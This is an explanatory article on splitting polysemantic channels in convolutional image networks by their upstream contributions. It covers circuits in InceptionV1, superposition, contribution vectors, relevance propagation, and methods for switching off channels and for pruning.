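# Splitting polysemantic convolutional channels by their upstream circuits

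## What splitting a channel means

Splitting a channel is a way of making an image-recognition network easier to interpret. A channel is a pattern detector in a layer of a convolutional neural network, and some channels respond to several unrelated things, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. To split such a channel, researchers identify which channels in the previous layer drive each response, then group the responses by those channels. Some methods also replace the channel with several new units, each of which handles one group of responses. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its individual parts and their connections.

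### Convolutional layers and channels

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually with three values per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes it through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of numbers called kernels slide across the input. At each position, the network multiplies the kernel's numbers, called weights, by the input values beneath them and adds up the products. *Convolutional Nets*, a chapter of Princeton University course notes, gives the example of a 3×3 kernel with 1s in the left column, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right. The sum is close to zero over a patch of flat colour, where the products cancel, and large over a vertical edge with a bright region to the left of a dark one. In a real network, training sets the weights.

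The sums for all positions form a new grid called a feature map, or channel. A layer typically has hundreds of channels. Papers also call a channel a neuron or a unit, although strictly a neuron is the channel's value at a single position.

After the first layer, the input to a channel is no longer the image but the channels of the layer before, its upstream channels. The channel has a separate kernel for each of them, and it adds the results together. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* works through a case with two input channels, where the first supplies 19 and the second 37, for a total of 56. To this total the network adds a bias, a constant that training also sets. The outcome is the pre-activation. (Some texts, the Princeton notes among them, use that word for the sum before the bias; the work on splitting includes the bias.)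 Finally the network applies a nonlinearity, most often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

pre-activation = bias + share of upstream channel 1 + share of upstream channel 2 + …

activation = max(0, pre-activation)

In the textbook example, a bias of −10 would turn the total of 56 into a pre-activation of 46, which ReLU would leave unchanged. A bias of −60 would give a pre-activation of −4, which ReLU would set to zero.

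Everything that follows depends on the first of these two lines. Because the pre-activation is a sum, anyone with access to the network can compute how much of it came from each upstream channel. The sum is simplest in a 1×1 convolution, where the kernel covers a single position. Each upstream channel then has one weight, and its share is that weight times its activation.

### Seeing what a channel responds to

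Researchers infer which pattern a channel detects by looking at images that activate the channel strongly, because the weights aren't labeled with it. They get these images in two ways.

One way to study a channel is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the channel most, called its reference images. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), one of the main works on splitting, keeps 100 per channel from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into classes such as "digital clock" and "cauliflower". It ranks the photographs by the channel's highest value at any position and crops each photograph to the part that matters for the channel.

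The other way is to make an image that strongly activates the channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the procedure. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the channel's activation, adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained patterns that activate the channel but do not occur in photographs. Practitioners therefore add constraints, such as penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at each step to favour patterns that still activate the channel after such changes.

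Photographs show how the channel behaves on real data over a range of activation strengths, but some of the things in a photograph merely accompany whatever activates the channel. An optimised image is better evidence of cause, because the procedure put its contents there to raise the activation. However, it usually shows one extreme example and can leave out other things that activate the channel just as readily. In one case from *Feature Visualization*, a single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimised several images together, with a reward for differing from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. The photographs supported this description, since one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

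### Polysemantic channels

A channel is *monosemantic*, or pure, if it responds to one thing, and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known polysemantic channel is 4e:55, which is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in the image classifier InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

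The optimised images contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that they don't simply share some subtle visual property, such as a rounded shape with two bright spots. The earlier 2017 work described the same unit a little differently, as responding to two types of animal face (cats and foxes) and to car bodies. The number of meanings a channel has depends partly on how finely the observer divides them.

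A channel can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads whether they face left or right, and "dog head" describes all of these images. No comparable description covers both the cats' legs and the car bonnets that another channel responds to.

Polysemantic channels make it hard to explain a network by its connections. Olah and colleagues study *circuits*, which are sets of features (properties of the input that the network represents) and the weights that connect them. A positive weight means that the earlier channel excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. If the earlier channel detects wheels and the later one detects cars, a positive weight between them is easy to understand. If each channel instead has five meanings, there are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to pair a meaning of the first with a meaning of the second,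 and a single weight serves all of them. (In a convolution this weight may be a small grid of numbers, but all 25 pairs share the same grid.) Perhaps only one pairing is useful and the other 24 are side effects. The weight would be the same whichever pairing was the useful one, so an analyst cannot identify that pairing from the weight.

### Superposition and other causes

A common explanation for why training produces such channels is *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, which for a convolutional layer means more features than channels. Each feature is then a direction, meaning a particular mixture of channels, instead of a single channel. A layer with n channels has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right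 angles. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, others that share its channels appear slightly active too.

Three features can share two channels if, for example, they are represented by three arrows of length 1 on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along the other two arrows gives −0.5 each, and a ReLU turns both into zero, so the layer stores the feature without error. If the first and second features are both present at strength 1, reading along either of their arrows gives 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as the features seldom occur together, and photographs that contain both a cat's face and the front of a car are presumably rare.

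Elhage and colleagues found superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (mostly absent), the network stored more than two, with some interference between them. Linear networks, which lack the ReLU, never stored more than two. The experiments show that superposition can happen, but not how much of the polysemanticity in real image networks comes from it, and the researchers call it "very unclear" what generalises. InceptionV1 provides suggestive evidence, because a clean car detector in one layer is followed in the next by a car feature spread over channels that mostly detect dogs.

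Polysemantic channels can also arise when a layer has enough channels to give each feature its own. For example, a layer with two channels might store the sum of two features in one channel and their difference in the other, so that each channel responds to both features. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, list this misalignment between features and channels as one hypothesis. Another is that noise during training, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units, encourages a network to keep redundant copies of a feature across several channels. They also point out that a network's features need not match human concepts. Some channels that look polysemantic may therefore have a single meaning that no one has recognised, though this is hard to believe of 4e:55.

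### The hypothesis behind splitting

Channel splitting requires only that the different meanings of a channel reach it through different upstream channels, so we don't need to decide between these causes. Dreyer and colleagues hypothesise that a channel is polysemantic because several circuits run through it. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the splitting methods, assumes that if two activations of the same channel come from distinct concepts, the network should have used different upstream circuits to produce them.

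For example, a hypothetical channel could have a bias of −1 and take input from three upstream channels, which detect whiskers (weight 2), headlights (weight 2) and edges (weight 0.5).

| Photograph | Share from whiskers | Share from headlights | Share from edges | Bias | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Car | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | −1 | 6 |

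The channel's output is 6 for both photographs, but the shares differ, so we can use them to tell the photographs apart. A list of these shares is called a *contribution vector*.

The hypothesis is plausible because a channel applies the same weights to every image, so any difference in how two images activate it must come from upstream. But it is still an assumption, and it can fail. If one upstream channel already mixed whiskers with headlights, the cat and the car would produce the same row in the table and could not be told apart at this layer. Tracing the full circuit back through earlier layers might help, but the splitting methods use only the layer just before, and Dreyer and colleagues leave full circuits to future work.

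The goal of splitting polysemantic neurons predates the methods for doing it. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that it might be possible to "unfold" a network, turning each polysemantic neuron into several pure features, but they offered no procedure for this. The alternative they considered was to train networks that have no polysemantic neurons.

### Virtual neurons and explicit sub-neurons

Later researchers have used "splitting" in two senses. Dreyer and colleagues sort a channel's activations into groups with similar contribution vectors and call each group a *virtual neuron*. The invented example would have a cat group and a car group. They compute a new photograph's contribution vector and assign the photograph to the nearest group. The network does not change, and the virtual neurons are labels that an observer attaches to its activity.

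An *explicit sub-neuron* is a new unit inside the network with its own incoming weights. The invented channel could be split into two sub-neurons. The cat sub-neuron takes the whole whisker weight, half of the edge weight and half of the bias, and the car sub-neuron takes the whole headlight weight and the other halves. On the cat photograph, the cat sub-neuron gives 6 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 6 and the car sub-neuron gives 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. On the car photograph, the values are swapped. In both cases they sum to the original pre-activation of 6, so the later layers receive the same input as before.

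Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue for explicit sub-neurons because many interpretability tools need an actual unit to work on. Researchers can optimise an image to maximise an explicit sub-neuron's activation, but this is difficult or impossible for a virtual neuron, which has no activation of its own. When they split a channel that responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, the optimised images for the two new units showed each subject more cleanly than the original channel's image did, though traces of cauliflower remained in the clock image. Researchers can also suppress or amplify an explicit sub-neuron, which lets them test what happens downstream when the network loses one meaning and keeps the other.

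A virtual split does not change the network, so it cannot damage it. An explicit split rewrites the weights, and the new weights must be chosen so that the parts still add up to the original channel. Hesse and colleagues split channels explicitly using class labels, the names of the objects in the photographs. Bağcı and colleagues do so without labels. Both constructions are meant to reproduce the original channel exactly. Sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative, learn a new set of features for a whole layer and only approximate the original activations.

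To split a channel, researchers first choose one that seems to have more than one meaning. They collect its strongest activations, measure how much each upstream channel contributed to them, and group the activations with similar contributions. This completes a virtual split. For an explicit split, they also divide the channel's weights among new sub-neurons and connect these to the rest of the network. In both cases, they still have to test whether the split agrees with what the network computes and whether each part has a single meaning.

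## Reading by hand how earlier channels give a channel its meanings

Before anyone had a method for splitting channels, Olah and colleagues traced by hand how the channels in one layer of InceptionV1 combine to form those in the next. Two of their circuits, one for cars and one for dog heads, show how a channel can depend on several different inputs and still have only one meaning.

### How to read the weights

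The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four indices: horizontal position, vertical position, upstream channel and downstream channel. As Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights*, fixing the two channels leaves a flat grid of numbers, the kernel, which can be drawn as a picture. A positive number at the top of the grid means that upstream activity in the upper part of the area the kernel covers excites the downstream channel. The grid is hard to interpret without knowing what both channels detect, so *Visualizing Weights* labels each channel with an optimised image.

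A simple case is a channel in an early layer that detects curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. One of its inputs is a cruder curve detector with the same orientation. In the 5×5 kernel between them, the large positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The later channel therefore responds most when the cruder detector is active at every point along the curve. The weights from detectors for the opposite orientation are negative at the same points.

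Many of InceptionV1's 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions take their input from a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. Bottleneck channels are often polysemantic, because a few of them carry a lot of information. The researchers skip over these channels by multiplying the weights into and out of each one and adding up the products. The sums are called expanded weights. If a window channel has a weight of 0.5 into a bottleneck channel, and that channel has a weight of 2 into a car detector, this route adds 1 to the expanded weight from the window channel to the car detector.

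The shortcut ignores the ReLU in between, which sometimes matters. Voss and colleagues describe a channel that detects boundaries between fine and smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. It takes input from "fine on the left" channels and "fine on the right" channels. Fine texture on the left excites the "left" channels and inhibits the "right" ones. Suppose these two weights are +1 and −1, and each kind of channel has a weight of +1 into the boundary detector. The expanded weight is then 1 − 1 = 0, as if fine texture on the left had no effect. But in the network, fine texture of strength 3 on the left gives 3 in the "left" channel and max(0, −3) = 0 in the "right" channel, so the boundary detector receives 3. Expanded weights can be misleading in this way for any channel that has more than one way of becoming active, including polysemantic channels.

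### The car circuit

Unit 447 of layer mixed4c, or 4c:447, detects cars. Olah and colleagues explain it using three channels in the previous layer, mixed4b. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) report in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* that these three channels have the largest weights.

| Upstream channel | What it detects | Effect at the top of the kernel | Effect at the bottom of the kernel |
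|---|---|---|---|
| 4b:237 | Car windows | Excites | Inhibits |
| 4b:491 | Car bodies | Excites | Excites more strongly |
| 4b:373 | Wheels | Inhibits | Excites |

The positions of the weights make this a detector for cars rather than just car parts. For example, a kernel with only two positions, top and bottom, might have weights of +2 and −1 for windows, +1 and +2 for bodies, and −1 and +2 for wheels. An upright car has windows at the top and its body and wheels at the bottom. If each has strength 1 and we ignore the bias, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. An upside-down car has windows at the bottom and the rest at the top, so the total is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which ReLU sets to zero.

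For the same channel, Voss and colleagues also optimised an image at each kernel position for the weighted mixture of all the upstream channels. The resulting grid shows that the channel "broadly responds to window features above wheel features". This method is a useful check on the choice of three inputs because it includes all the others too. It works less well for a polysemantic channel, because one image per position cannot show several very different things.

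Rajaram and colleagues later searched for the car circuit automatically. They ran 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars through the network and picked the five channels in each of three layers (4b, 4c and 4d) that were most strongly connected on those photographs. Their selection included all four channels of the circuit found by hand, plus car detectors in each layer that the hand analysis had missed.

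### How the car feature spreads into dog channels

Olah and colleagues found that the car feature from 4c:447 spreads over a number of channels in layer 4d that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, instead of feeding another clean car detector. Their diagram shows three of these channels, 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417.

Olah and colleagues took this as evidence of superposition because the network detects cars cleanly in 4c:447 before mixing them with dogs. If the network had never managed to tell cars from dogs, channels that respond to both would be an unavoidable by-product. They suggest that mixing saves channels for more important tasks. A later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

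The argument rules out the possibility that the network could not separate the two features, but it leaves other explanations open. The blog post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that training often finds a solution that is good but not the best, and such a solution may mix unrelated features by accident. If the features seldom occur together, the mixing rarely causes errors, so training does little to undo it. Superposition in the strict sense also requires the layer to represent more features than it has channels, which no one can establish from a few channels in 4d. The mixing may also be less thorough than the original account suggests, since the automatic search by Rajaram and colleagues found channels in 4d that they describe as selective for cars.

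Splitting depends more on where the features mix than on why. If a channel in 4d responds to dogs and also takes input from 4c:447, its car responses come from a clean car detector and its dog responses presumably come from other channels. Splitting methods rely on this difference. Reading the inputs by hand is harder one layer later, in 4e, which contains the cat-and-car channel 4e:55. Some inputs to that layer already respond to both dogs and cars, so an analyst can't give each of them a single label. The contribution vectors may still differ, because a car and a dog can activate different combinations of the mixed channels, but the analyst has to measure them to find out.

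### The dog-head circuit

About a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many channels for recognising them. One circuit runs through four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c, and ends in channels that respond to dog heads facing either left or right.

The network has two mirror-image pathways that span three layers, one for dogs facing left and one for dogs facing right. The channels in each pathway excite the next channels in the same pathway and inhibit their counterparts in the other, so a left-facing head raises the "left" activations and lowers the "right" ones. Some channels detect a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only when it is on the correct side of the neck.

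The two pathways then join in the final channels, which have positive weights from both, in a different spatial arrangement for each pathway. The region of excitation extends from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in another for right-facing heads, which lets the snouts converge on the same point. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". It surprised them, because the network could have had a much cruder dog detector that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They add that some parts of the head influence the later detectors without passing through either pathway.

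Experimental evidence also suggests that the network uses these pathways. Olah's lecture slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, report that the network misclassifies right-facing animals when researchers remove the channel for right-facing heads and necks.

### Three patterns of wiring

The examples so far fall into three patterns. In each of them, two photographs can activate the same channel through different inputs.

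| Pattern | Example | Why the inputs may differ between photographs | Reason to split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts combine into one meaning | Windows, bodies and wheels in a car detector | One photograph shows the wheels and another cuts them off | No |
| Several routes lead to one meaning | Left-facing and right-facing heads in a dog-head detector | The dogs face in different directions | No |
| Unrelated meanings share a channel | Cat faces and car fronts in 4e:55 | One photograph shows a cat and the other a car | Yes |

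Olah and colleagues call a channel "multifaceted" if it responds to several different cases, related or not. People know that the left and right profiles both belong to a dog, but they cannot learn this just from the fact that the profiles reach the channel through different inputs.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) describes two experiments that illustrate the problem. The first concerns a channel in AlexNet, an older image classifier, that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If terriers and cylinders shared some hidden visual property, the same kernels should produce both responses. To test this, the researchers estimated how much each kernel in the earlier layers mattered for the response to terriers and kept only the most important ones, then did the same for cylinders.

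The kernels that preserved the response to terriers did not preserve the response to cylinders, and vice versa. The two sets overlapped in the first layer, which detects simple features such as edges, and diverged in later layers. As a control, the researchers divided the same images at random into two mixed groups, and the kernels for the two groups were much the same. This is good evidence that the channel has two separate circuits. However, the researchers had trained this version of AlexNet to push many of its weights towards zero, which may have made the circuits easier to separate than in an ordinary network.

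In the second experiment, the same procedure also separated the inputs of a channel with only one apparent meaning, a detector of concentric circles. The researchers showed it quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and at different angles. The kernels they kept for one arc preserved the response to larger and smaller arcs at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. When they chose an arc at a different angle, they got a second set of kernels, and fewer than a tenth of all the kernels in the two sets combined were in both.

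A circle detector uses different kernels for different parts of the circle, but few people would call it polysemantic for that reason. Separate circuits are therefore evidence that a channel has several meanings, but not proof. Methods that group activations by their upstream drivers have the same problem, and may split a channel that has only one meaning.

### What hand analysis can establish

Hand analysis can produce strong evidence about a particular circuit, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. The most demanding test of this kind was on the curve detectors. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the researchers' understanding of how the network detects curves. The artificial detectors behaved much like the trained ones. For the car circuit,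 Olah and colleagues present the layout of the weights and the optimised images. This evidence is convincing, but it tests their explanation less severely.

Reading weights by hand is slow. At the time of the slides, the researchers had analysed thousands of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons and understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", with the best coverage in the early layers. A channel with 500 upstream channels and a 5×5 kernel for each has 12,500 weights, and tracing further back multiplies the connections. Hamblin and colleagues counted 12,864 kernels leading to one channel in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. Their automatic method reduced these to 13 that closely reproduced the channel's activations. From the resulting diagram, the channel appears mainly to detect a magenta dot, although its optimised image had looked far more complicated.

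Analysts who work by hand usually look at the largest weights and ignore the rest. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much this leaves out, and that polysemantic neurons suggest the small weights could be important. For example, a channel's secondary meaning might depend on many weights that are each too small to attract an analyst's attention.

Large weights are not always the important ones either. Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on images that each combined two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They used several methods to find the circuit that detected each object, then cut the connections between its first two layers. Cutting circuits chosen by weight size had a negligible effect on classification, about the same as cutting random ones. Cutting circuits chosen by how active the channels were had a clear effect, which was larger still when the choice also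 considered how strongly each upstream channel influenced the next layer on those images. Hamblin and colleagues similarly found, in several networks, that circuits chosen by weight size reproduced a channel's activations less well than circuits chosen by methods that also used the network's responses to images.

These comparisons do not show that the hand-made car circuit is wrong, because they tested an automatic rule with no person checking whether the chosen channels made sense. But they do expose a limitation of reading weights alone, which is that weights don't show what drove a particular response. A large weight from a wheel channel adds nothing to the car detector when the photograph contains no wheels, so researchers also need the activations on that photograph.

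## Measuring which earlier channels drove an activation

A contribution vector combines the weights with the activations on a particular photograph. A hypothetical channel with five upstream channels and a bias of −1 illustrates the calculation.

| Upstream channel | Weight | Activation (car) | Contribution (car) | Activation (cat) | Contribution (cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
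| Window | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat eye | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Whisker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shiny surface | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total with bias | | | 8 | | 8 |

Both photographs give a pre-activation of 8, but the contribution vector is (6, 2, 0, 0, 1) for the car and (0, 0, 6, 2, 1) for the cat.

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Here only the shiny surface appears in both vectors, so the products add up to 1. Each vector has a length of √41, so the cosine similarity is 1/41, or about 0.02.

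Real channels can be less clear-cut. For the channel in the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, Hesse and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.47 between the two classes' average vectors.

### Exact contributions

For a 1×1 convolution or an ordinary linear layer, Bağcı and colleagues use the same product as the table, which is exact:

contribution of channel i = weight i × activation i

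The bias has no entry in the vector, because it is the same for every image and cannot help to distinguish them.

A contribution is negative when an active channel has a negative weight. An inactive channel always contributes zero, even when its inactivity matters. If the invented channel also had a weight of −3 from a dog detector, it would respond to the car partly because the photograph contained no dog, but the dog detector's entry would be 0.

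Bağcı and colleagues then divide each vector by its length, so that they group activations by which upstream channels were involved rather than how strongly. Suppose a faint car and a faint cat activate the same upstream channels as before, but at a third of the strength. Their vectors are (2, 0.67, 0, 0, 0.33) and (0, 0, 2, 0.67, 0.33). The faint car is about 3.0 away from the faint cat but about 4.3 away from the original car, so a method that groups nearby vectors might put it with the faint cat. After normalisation, both cars have the vector (0.94, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.16).

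Normalisation matters most when activations vary widely in strength. Bağcı and colleagues collect up to 400,000 activations per channel. Dreyer and colleagues, whose formula does not include normalisation, use only 100 reference images per channel.

### Activation times gradient

Dreyer and colleagues and Hesse and colleagues use a more general formula:

contribution of channel i = activation i × gradient of the output with respect to activation i

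The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the upstream activation changes slightly. In the invented channel, raising the wheel activation by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, so the gradient is 2, the same as the weight. For a single linear layer, activation times gradient therefore still equals the exact contribution, as long as the channel is active. The general formula is useful because standard software can compute gradients through almost any sequence of layers.

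The two formulas differ when the ReLU is off. With a bias of −10, the car photograph would give a pre-activation of −1 and an output of 0. A small change upstream would leave the output at 0, so the gradient and all five contributions to the output would be 0. The contributions to the pre-activation would still be (6, 2, 0, 0, 1). Bağcı and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining the pre-activation. The choice makes no difference for a channel's strongest activations, because the ReLU is on.

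Researchers also have to decide how to handle the many positions in a feature map. Bağcı and colleagues compute a separate vector for each position, or for each patch in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Hesse and colleagues compute one vector per photograph. They sum the channel's activations over all positions, take the gradient of that sum, and then sum each upstream channel's products over all positions.

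Adding up over positions can mix two meanings in one vector. A photograph with the car on the left and the cat on the right would give (6, 2, 6, 2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with both the car's vector and the cat's. Keeping a separate vector for each position would avoid this. The mixing matters less for Hesse and colleagues because they then average the vectors over all the training images of a class, and images of one class, such as digital clocks, rarely also contain the other object, such as a cauliflower.

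### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Dreyer and colleagues derive their formula from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for explaining a network's output by working backwards from it. LRP assigns a number, the relevance, to the unit it is explaining and distributes this number over the layer below, then over the layer below that. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) gives the most basic rule, which divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

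relevance passed from unit j to input i = (contribution of i to j ÷ pre-activation of j) × relevance of j

For the car photograph, the channel's relevance is its activation, 8. The wheel channel receives 6/8 of this, which is 6, and the window and shiny-surface channels receive 2 and 1. These add up to 9, and the bias accounts for the remaining −1. If we leave the bias out of the denominator, the wheel channel receives 6/9 × 8 = 5.33 and the other shares shrink by the same factor, so the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction.

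To go back another layer, LRP adds up the relevance each channel receives from all the channels above it. If a curve detector supplied two-thirds of the wheel channel's pre-activation and half of the window channel's, its relevance would be 2/3 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 5.

In a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule gives the same result as activation times gradient at every layer, because the divisions cancel out, provided that the denominators include the biases. More refined versions of LRP add a small constant to the denominator or change the weights in the formula, so they can produce different vectors. Dreyer and colleagues use activation times gradient by default because it is efficient and works for many kinds of network. Hesse and colleagues note that LRP could replace activation times gradient in their method too, but found the simpler formula good enough. Dreyer and colleagues leave to future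 work the question of how much the choice affects the resulting split.

### Why activations alone are not enough

An earlier method compared photographs by the activations of a whole layer, without using the weights. This is simpler, but those activations reflect everything in the photograph, including things the channel ignores.

Suppose the invented channel has a sixth upstream channel, a grass detector with a weight of 0 and an activation of 10 on any photograph taken on a lawn. The upstream activations for a car on a lawn then have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for a cat on a lawn, but only 0.38 with those for the same car on a street. The car's contribution vector is the same in both places, because the grass detector contributes 10 × 0 = 0 on the lawn.

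Dreyer and colleagues found this problem in real networks. They took the 50 images that most strongly activated each channel in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, and measured the distance between each pair using contribution vectors, activations, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In all three networks, CLIP's distances agreed better with those from contribution vectors than with those from activations. For example, one channel responded to vegetation on the horizon, and the activations exaggerated the differences between its images when some contained aeroplanes or boats.

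CLIP received only the part of each image that mattered for the channel, while the other two measures used the full photograph. The test therefore favours a measure that ignores the background, which seems fair because a method for splitting a channel should ignore it too.

### Larger kernels, batch normalisation and skip connections

In a 3×3 convolution, each upstream channel contributes through nine weights, one per position. The simplest approach is to add up the nine products of weight and activation, which keeps the vector at one entry per upstream channel but loses the layout. For example, if the wheel channel's weights are −1 at the top and +2 at the bottom, and a photograph has wheels of strength 3 at both, the products are −3 and 6. Their sum is 3, the same as for a single wheel of strength 1.5 at the bottom. Keeping the products separate would preserve the difference but make the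 vector nine times as long. Bağcı and colleagues restrict their method to linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, where this problem doesn't arise.

Batch normalisation, which many networks apply after each convolution, is easier to deal with. It rescales each channel and shifts it by a constant. After training, the scale and shift are fixed, so an analyst can multiply the channel's weights by the scale and absorb the shift into the bias. A scale of 0.5 would turn the car's vector into (3, 1, 0, 0, 0.5), which points in the same direction. A negative scale would reverse both the cat's vector and the car's, so their cosine similarity would stay at 0.02.

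Skip connections can also make the vectors for different meanings more alike. A ResNet consists of blocks of two or three convolutions, and a skip connection usually adds a block's input to its output, channel by channel, before the last ReLU. Each output channel therefore also receives input from the channel with the same number in the previous block. If that earlier channel is already polysemantic, the vectors become more similar. In the invented example, a skip connection that added 6 on both photographs would raise the cosine similarity from 1/41 to 37/77, or 0.48.

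The "previous layer" of a channel at the end of a block could reasonably be either of two things. One is the input to the block's last convolution, which has 512 channels in the final blocks of ResNet-50. That convolution is 1×1, so the contributions are exact, but they leave out the skip connection. The other is the output of the previous block, which includes the skip connection, but then the gradient must pass through several convolutions and ReLUs. Dreyer and colleagues specify only "the next lower-level layer", and the README for their code does not identify which one they used.

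Bağcı and colleagues explain the output of a single linear layer. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, this layer has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so each contribution vector has 3,072 entries.

### One layer back or the whole circuit

Bağcı and colleagues describe looking only one layer back as common practice. Doing so keeps the vectors short and, in a linear layer, exact. A longer path might separate meanings that the previous layer already mixes, but it crosses ReLUs that switch on or off depending on the image, so activation times gradient no longer gives the effect of removing a channel. Two other methods build circuits that span several layers, but neither splits channels.

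### Switching channels off

Kwon, Lee and Choi (*Granular Concept Circuits*, 2025) measure the connection between two channels by setting the earlier one to zero and recording how far the later one falls. For the invented channel, setting the wheel channel to zero on the car photograph lowers the output from 8 to 2, and this drop of 6 equals the wheel channel's contribution. With a bias of −4, the output would fall from 5 to 0, a drop of only 5, because the ReLU prevents negative outputs.

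The researchers set negative scores to zero, so inhibitory connections do not count. They then divide each score by the total and call the result the neuron sensitivity score. They switch off one channel at a time because the number of combinations doubles with every additional channel. They could therefore miss a backup channel that takes over only when another is switched off.

A second score, the semantic flow score, measures whether the two channels respond to similar images. It is the share of the earlier channel's strongest images that are also among the later channel's strongest. If each channel has 50 such images and they share 20, the score is 0.4. Requiring this overlap makes the circuits easier to interpret, but it could lower the scores of channels that feed into a polysemantic channel. If half of the later channel's strongest images show cats, an earlier channel that detects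 only cars can score at most 0.5 when both channels have the same number of strongest images.

Kwon and colleagues build the circuits for a photograph by starting from channels whose activation on it ranks in the top 1% across all images. They connect each of these to the channels in the next layer that pass a threshold on both scores, and repeat this layer by layer until no connections remain. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. Some of the circuits shown follow the same channel number from block to block, such as channel 1617 through the three blocks of the last stage. Skip connections would explain this, since they carry each channel's values to the channel with the same number.

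Kwon and colleagues removed the circuits on 100 random ImageNet photographs and measured the network's score for the class. In ResNet-50, the average score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of random channels reduced it only to 15.66, and removing channels outside the circuits reduced it to 16.12. The circuits therefore contain channels that matter for classification. But they start from unusually active channels, so a stricter control would have removed other channels that were just as active. The test also removed all of a photograph's circuits together, so it cannot show that each one carries a separate concept.

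Switching channels off tests cause more directly than taking a gradient does, but it did not clearly rank connections better. When the researchers removed or restored connections in the last block of ResNet-50 in order of importance, the gradient-based ranking by Rajaram and colleagues did slightly better.

### Pruning down to a circuit

Hamblin and colleagues remove as much of the network as they can without changing the channel's response. They used this method in their experiments on terriers and metal cylinders. They don't retrain the network after pruning it, so whatever remains was already in the original network.

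To choose which kernels to keep, the researchers score each one using an extension of activation times gradient. They multiply each value that a kernel produces by the gradient of the target response, take the absolute value, and average over positions. For a kernel that feeds directly into the target activation, the gradient is 1, so the score is proportional to the size of the upstream channel's contribution. Because the score ignores sign, an inhibitory kernel can score as highly as an excitatory one. To find a circuit for a set of images, the researchers sum each kernel's scores over those images.

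They first tested whether small circuits could reproduce a channel's response in general. They took 60 channels from each of five networks, showed each network 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and kept between 0.1% and 99% of the relevant kernels. They measured success by the correlation between the channel's original activations and the pruned circuit's. Two other gradient-based scores worked about as well. One multiplies each weight by its gradient, and the other repeats this calculation over ten rounds of pruning, because a kernel's importance can change once others are removed.

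The channels varied widely in how much pruning they tolerated. In the version of AlexNet trained to have many small weights, every channel in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 after half of its kernels were pruned. Some channels still did well with only 0.1% of their kernels. At that level, however, pruning disconnected about 81% of this network's circuits from the input, and the researchers counted their correlation as zero.

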